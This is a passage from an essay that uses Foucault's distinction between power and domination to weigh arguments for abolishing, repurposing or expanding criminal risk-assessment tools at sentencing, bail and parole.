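One reply is that Foucault never meant his histories to pass judgment. They show that people made a category such as "the delinquent" at a certain time and for certain purposes, so others can change it. Foucault said in a 1983 interview that his point was "not that everything is bad, but that everything is dangerous". This explains why he wanted people to examine the humane prison as closely as the cruel one, but it doesn't help a legislator choose between two dangerous options.

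In an interview in January 1984, a few months before he died, Foucault distinguished ordinary relations of power, in which people try to influence one another and can push back, from states of domination, in which the relation has become fixed and one side has almost no room to act. He saw nothing wrong with a teacher passing on knowledge to a pupil who knows less, but he objected to subjecting the pupil to the teacher's arbitrary authority. Habermas hoped for communication free of power. Foucault thought this impossible, and wanted laws, techniques of management and personal ethics that would let people live within power relations with "as little domination as possible".

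A classification is worse if the people in it cannot find out about it, dispute it or get out of it by changing what they do. By that standard, the Chicago scores that went more than two years without an update were worse than the parole tables that Illinois corrected from new results, and a secret gang label was worse than a conviction that the defendant could appeal. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI*, part of a campaign for British rules, similarly calls for people to have a right to know about AI-assisted decisions that affect them and enough information to challenge those decisions.

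The reply still depends on the premise that domination is bad, which Foucault asserted but did not defend. It also leaves hard cases open. A man in prison for repeated violence has very little room to act, and so did the partner he terrorised. Under the test, both are dominated, but a court needs a view about responsibility and harm to decide between them. Fraser was right that Foucault does not supply one. A critic of crime prediction can take that view from elsewhere, using the presumption of innocence to explain what is wrong with a score, and use Foucault to work out how officials came to accept it. Foucault's account of power and knowledge does not rule this out, since he did not equate the two.

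### Abolition, support or fewer prisoners

People who accept much of this criticism disagree about what to do. Schwerzmann (2021), in *Abolish! Against the Use of Risk Assessment Algorithms at Sentencing*, wants American courts to stop using the tools at sentencing. She argues that a prediction reduces a defendant's life to "a present inescapably doomed by its past", and that decisions based on predictions gradually change reality to match the predictions. Using Foucault's account of biopolitics, the management of whole populations, she also argues that the tools turn justice into risk management while exposing poor Black and Brown communities to more risk. Correcting bias would not meet these objections. Following the philosopher Jacques Derrida, she holds that justice must concern an irreplaceable individual in a unique situation.

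Her argument about feedback depends on scores changing enough decisions to affect what happens later, and the studies of American judges found mostly small effects. Those effects might still add up. Benjamin Laufer, in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (2020), simulated courts scoring the same people repeatedly and found that a bias too slight to notice in one decision could grow over many. He concluded that such tools need new methods of development and auditing, a milder remedy than abolition.

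Schwerzmann's argument about the individual does not depend on measured effects, but it assumes either that courts can stop judging people by what they are expected to do, or that a judge's unaided guess wrongs them less than a score does. Courts could avoid such predictions at sentencing, where a judge can punish the act alone. Avoiding them is much harder at a bail or parole hearing, because the decision is partly about what the person will do next.

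In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the American legal scholar Sandra Mayson argued that any method of prediction projects past inequality into the future, whether a judge or a computer makes the prediction, so rejecting algorithms would not solve the problem. She suggested that officials respond to high risk with support instead of restraint where possible. A person wrongly flagged as high risk would then receive help he did not need, which is much less harmful than being jailed.

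This assumes that the help exists and works, and that officials who would use the label for something else don't see it. Chicago's police offered social services in the same letter that threatened the highest possible charges. The Ministry of Justice's *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice* (2026) reports similar worries from a panel that first met in June and advises on a separate British programme for children. Members said that describing children in terms of "risk" could help to criminalise them, and preferred to speak of needs and strengths. Some pointed out that identifying a concern about a child does not mean anyone has the capacity to act on it.

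The ministry introduces the programme by stating that 80 per cent of prolific adult offenders received their first caution or conviction as children. This reasons backward from adult offenders to their childhoods, as de Laat found in the psychiatrists Foucault described. Before choosing whom to help, a service would need to know what share of cautioned children become prolific offenders, and the ministry's figure does not provide this.

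The European ban also covers tools meant to help the people they assess. The children's risk tool in the Commission's example is likely to be illegal even though the police refer the children to youth care services as well as registering and monitoring them. A service following Mayson's advice in the EU would be safer predicting which children need housing or treatment than which will offend.

Christopher Slobogin, an American law professor, wants courts and parole boards to rely more on risk tools. In *Preventive Justice* (2021), he proposes that the law set a range of sentences according to what the offender deserves. A prisoner would go free after serving the minimum unless a statistical tool showed a high risk of violent crime. He cites an estimate, from an audit of prisoners in three states, that roughly half could leave if danger to the community were the only reason for holding them.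 He objects that officials can ignore existing tools. In a 2016 study of Virginia, judges imprisoned 42 per cent of the people the tool had recommended for alternatives to prison.

Slobogin shares Foucault's premise that prison can make people more likely to offend, and he uses it to argue for risk scores that would keep more people out of prison. His plan resembles the indeterminate sentence in Illinois, except that the limits would depend on what the offender deserves and release would be the default. He has to assume that tools can identify violent offenders without flagging large numbers of harmless prisoners, which the British results make doubtful. A low threshold for "high risk" would keep people in prison despite the default of release. He also has to assume that legislators would set the minimum of each sentencing range low enough to matter, and would keep the rule after a prisoner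 released under it killed someone.
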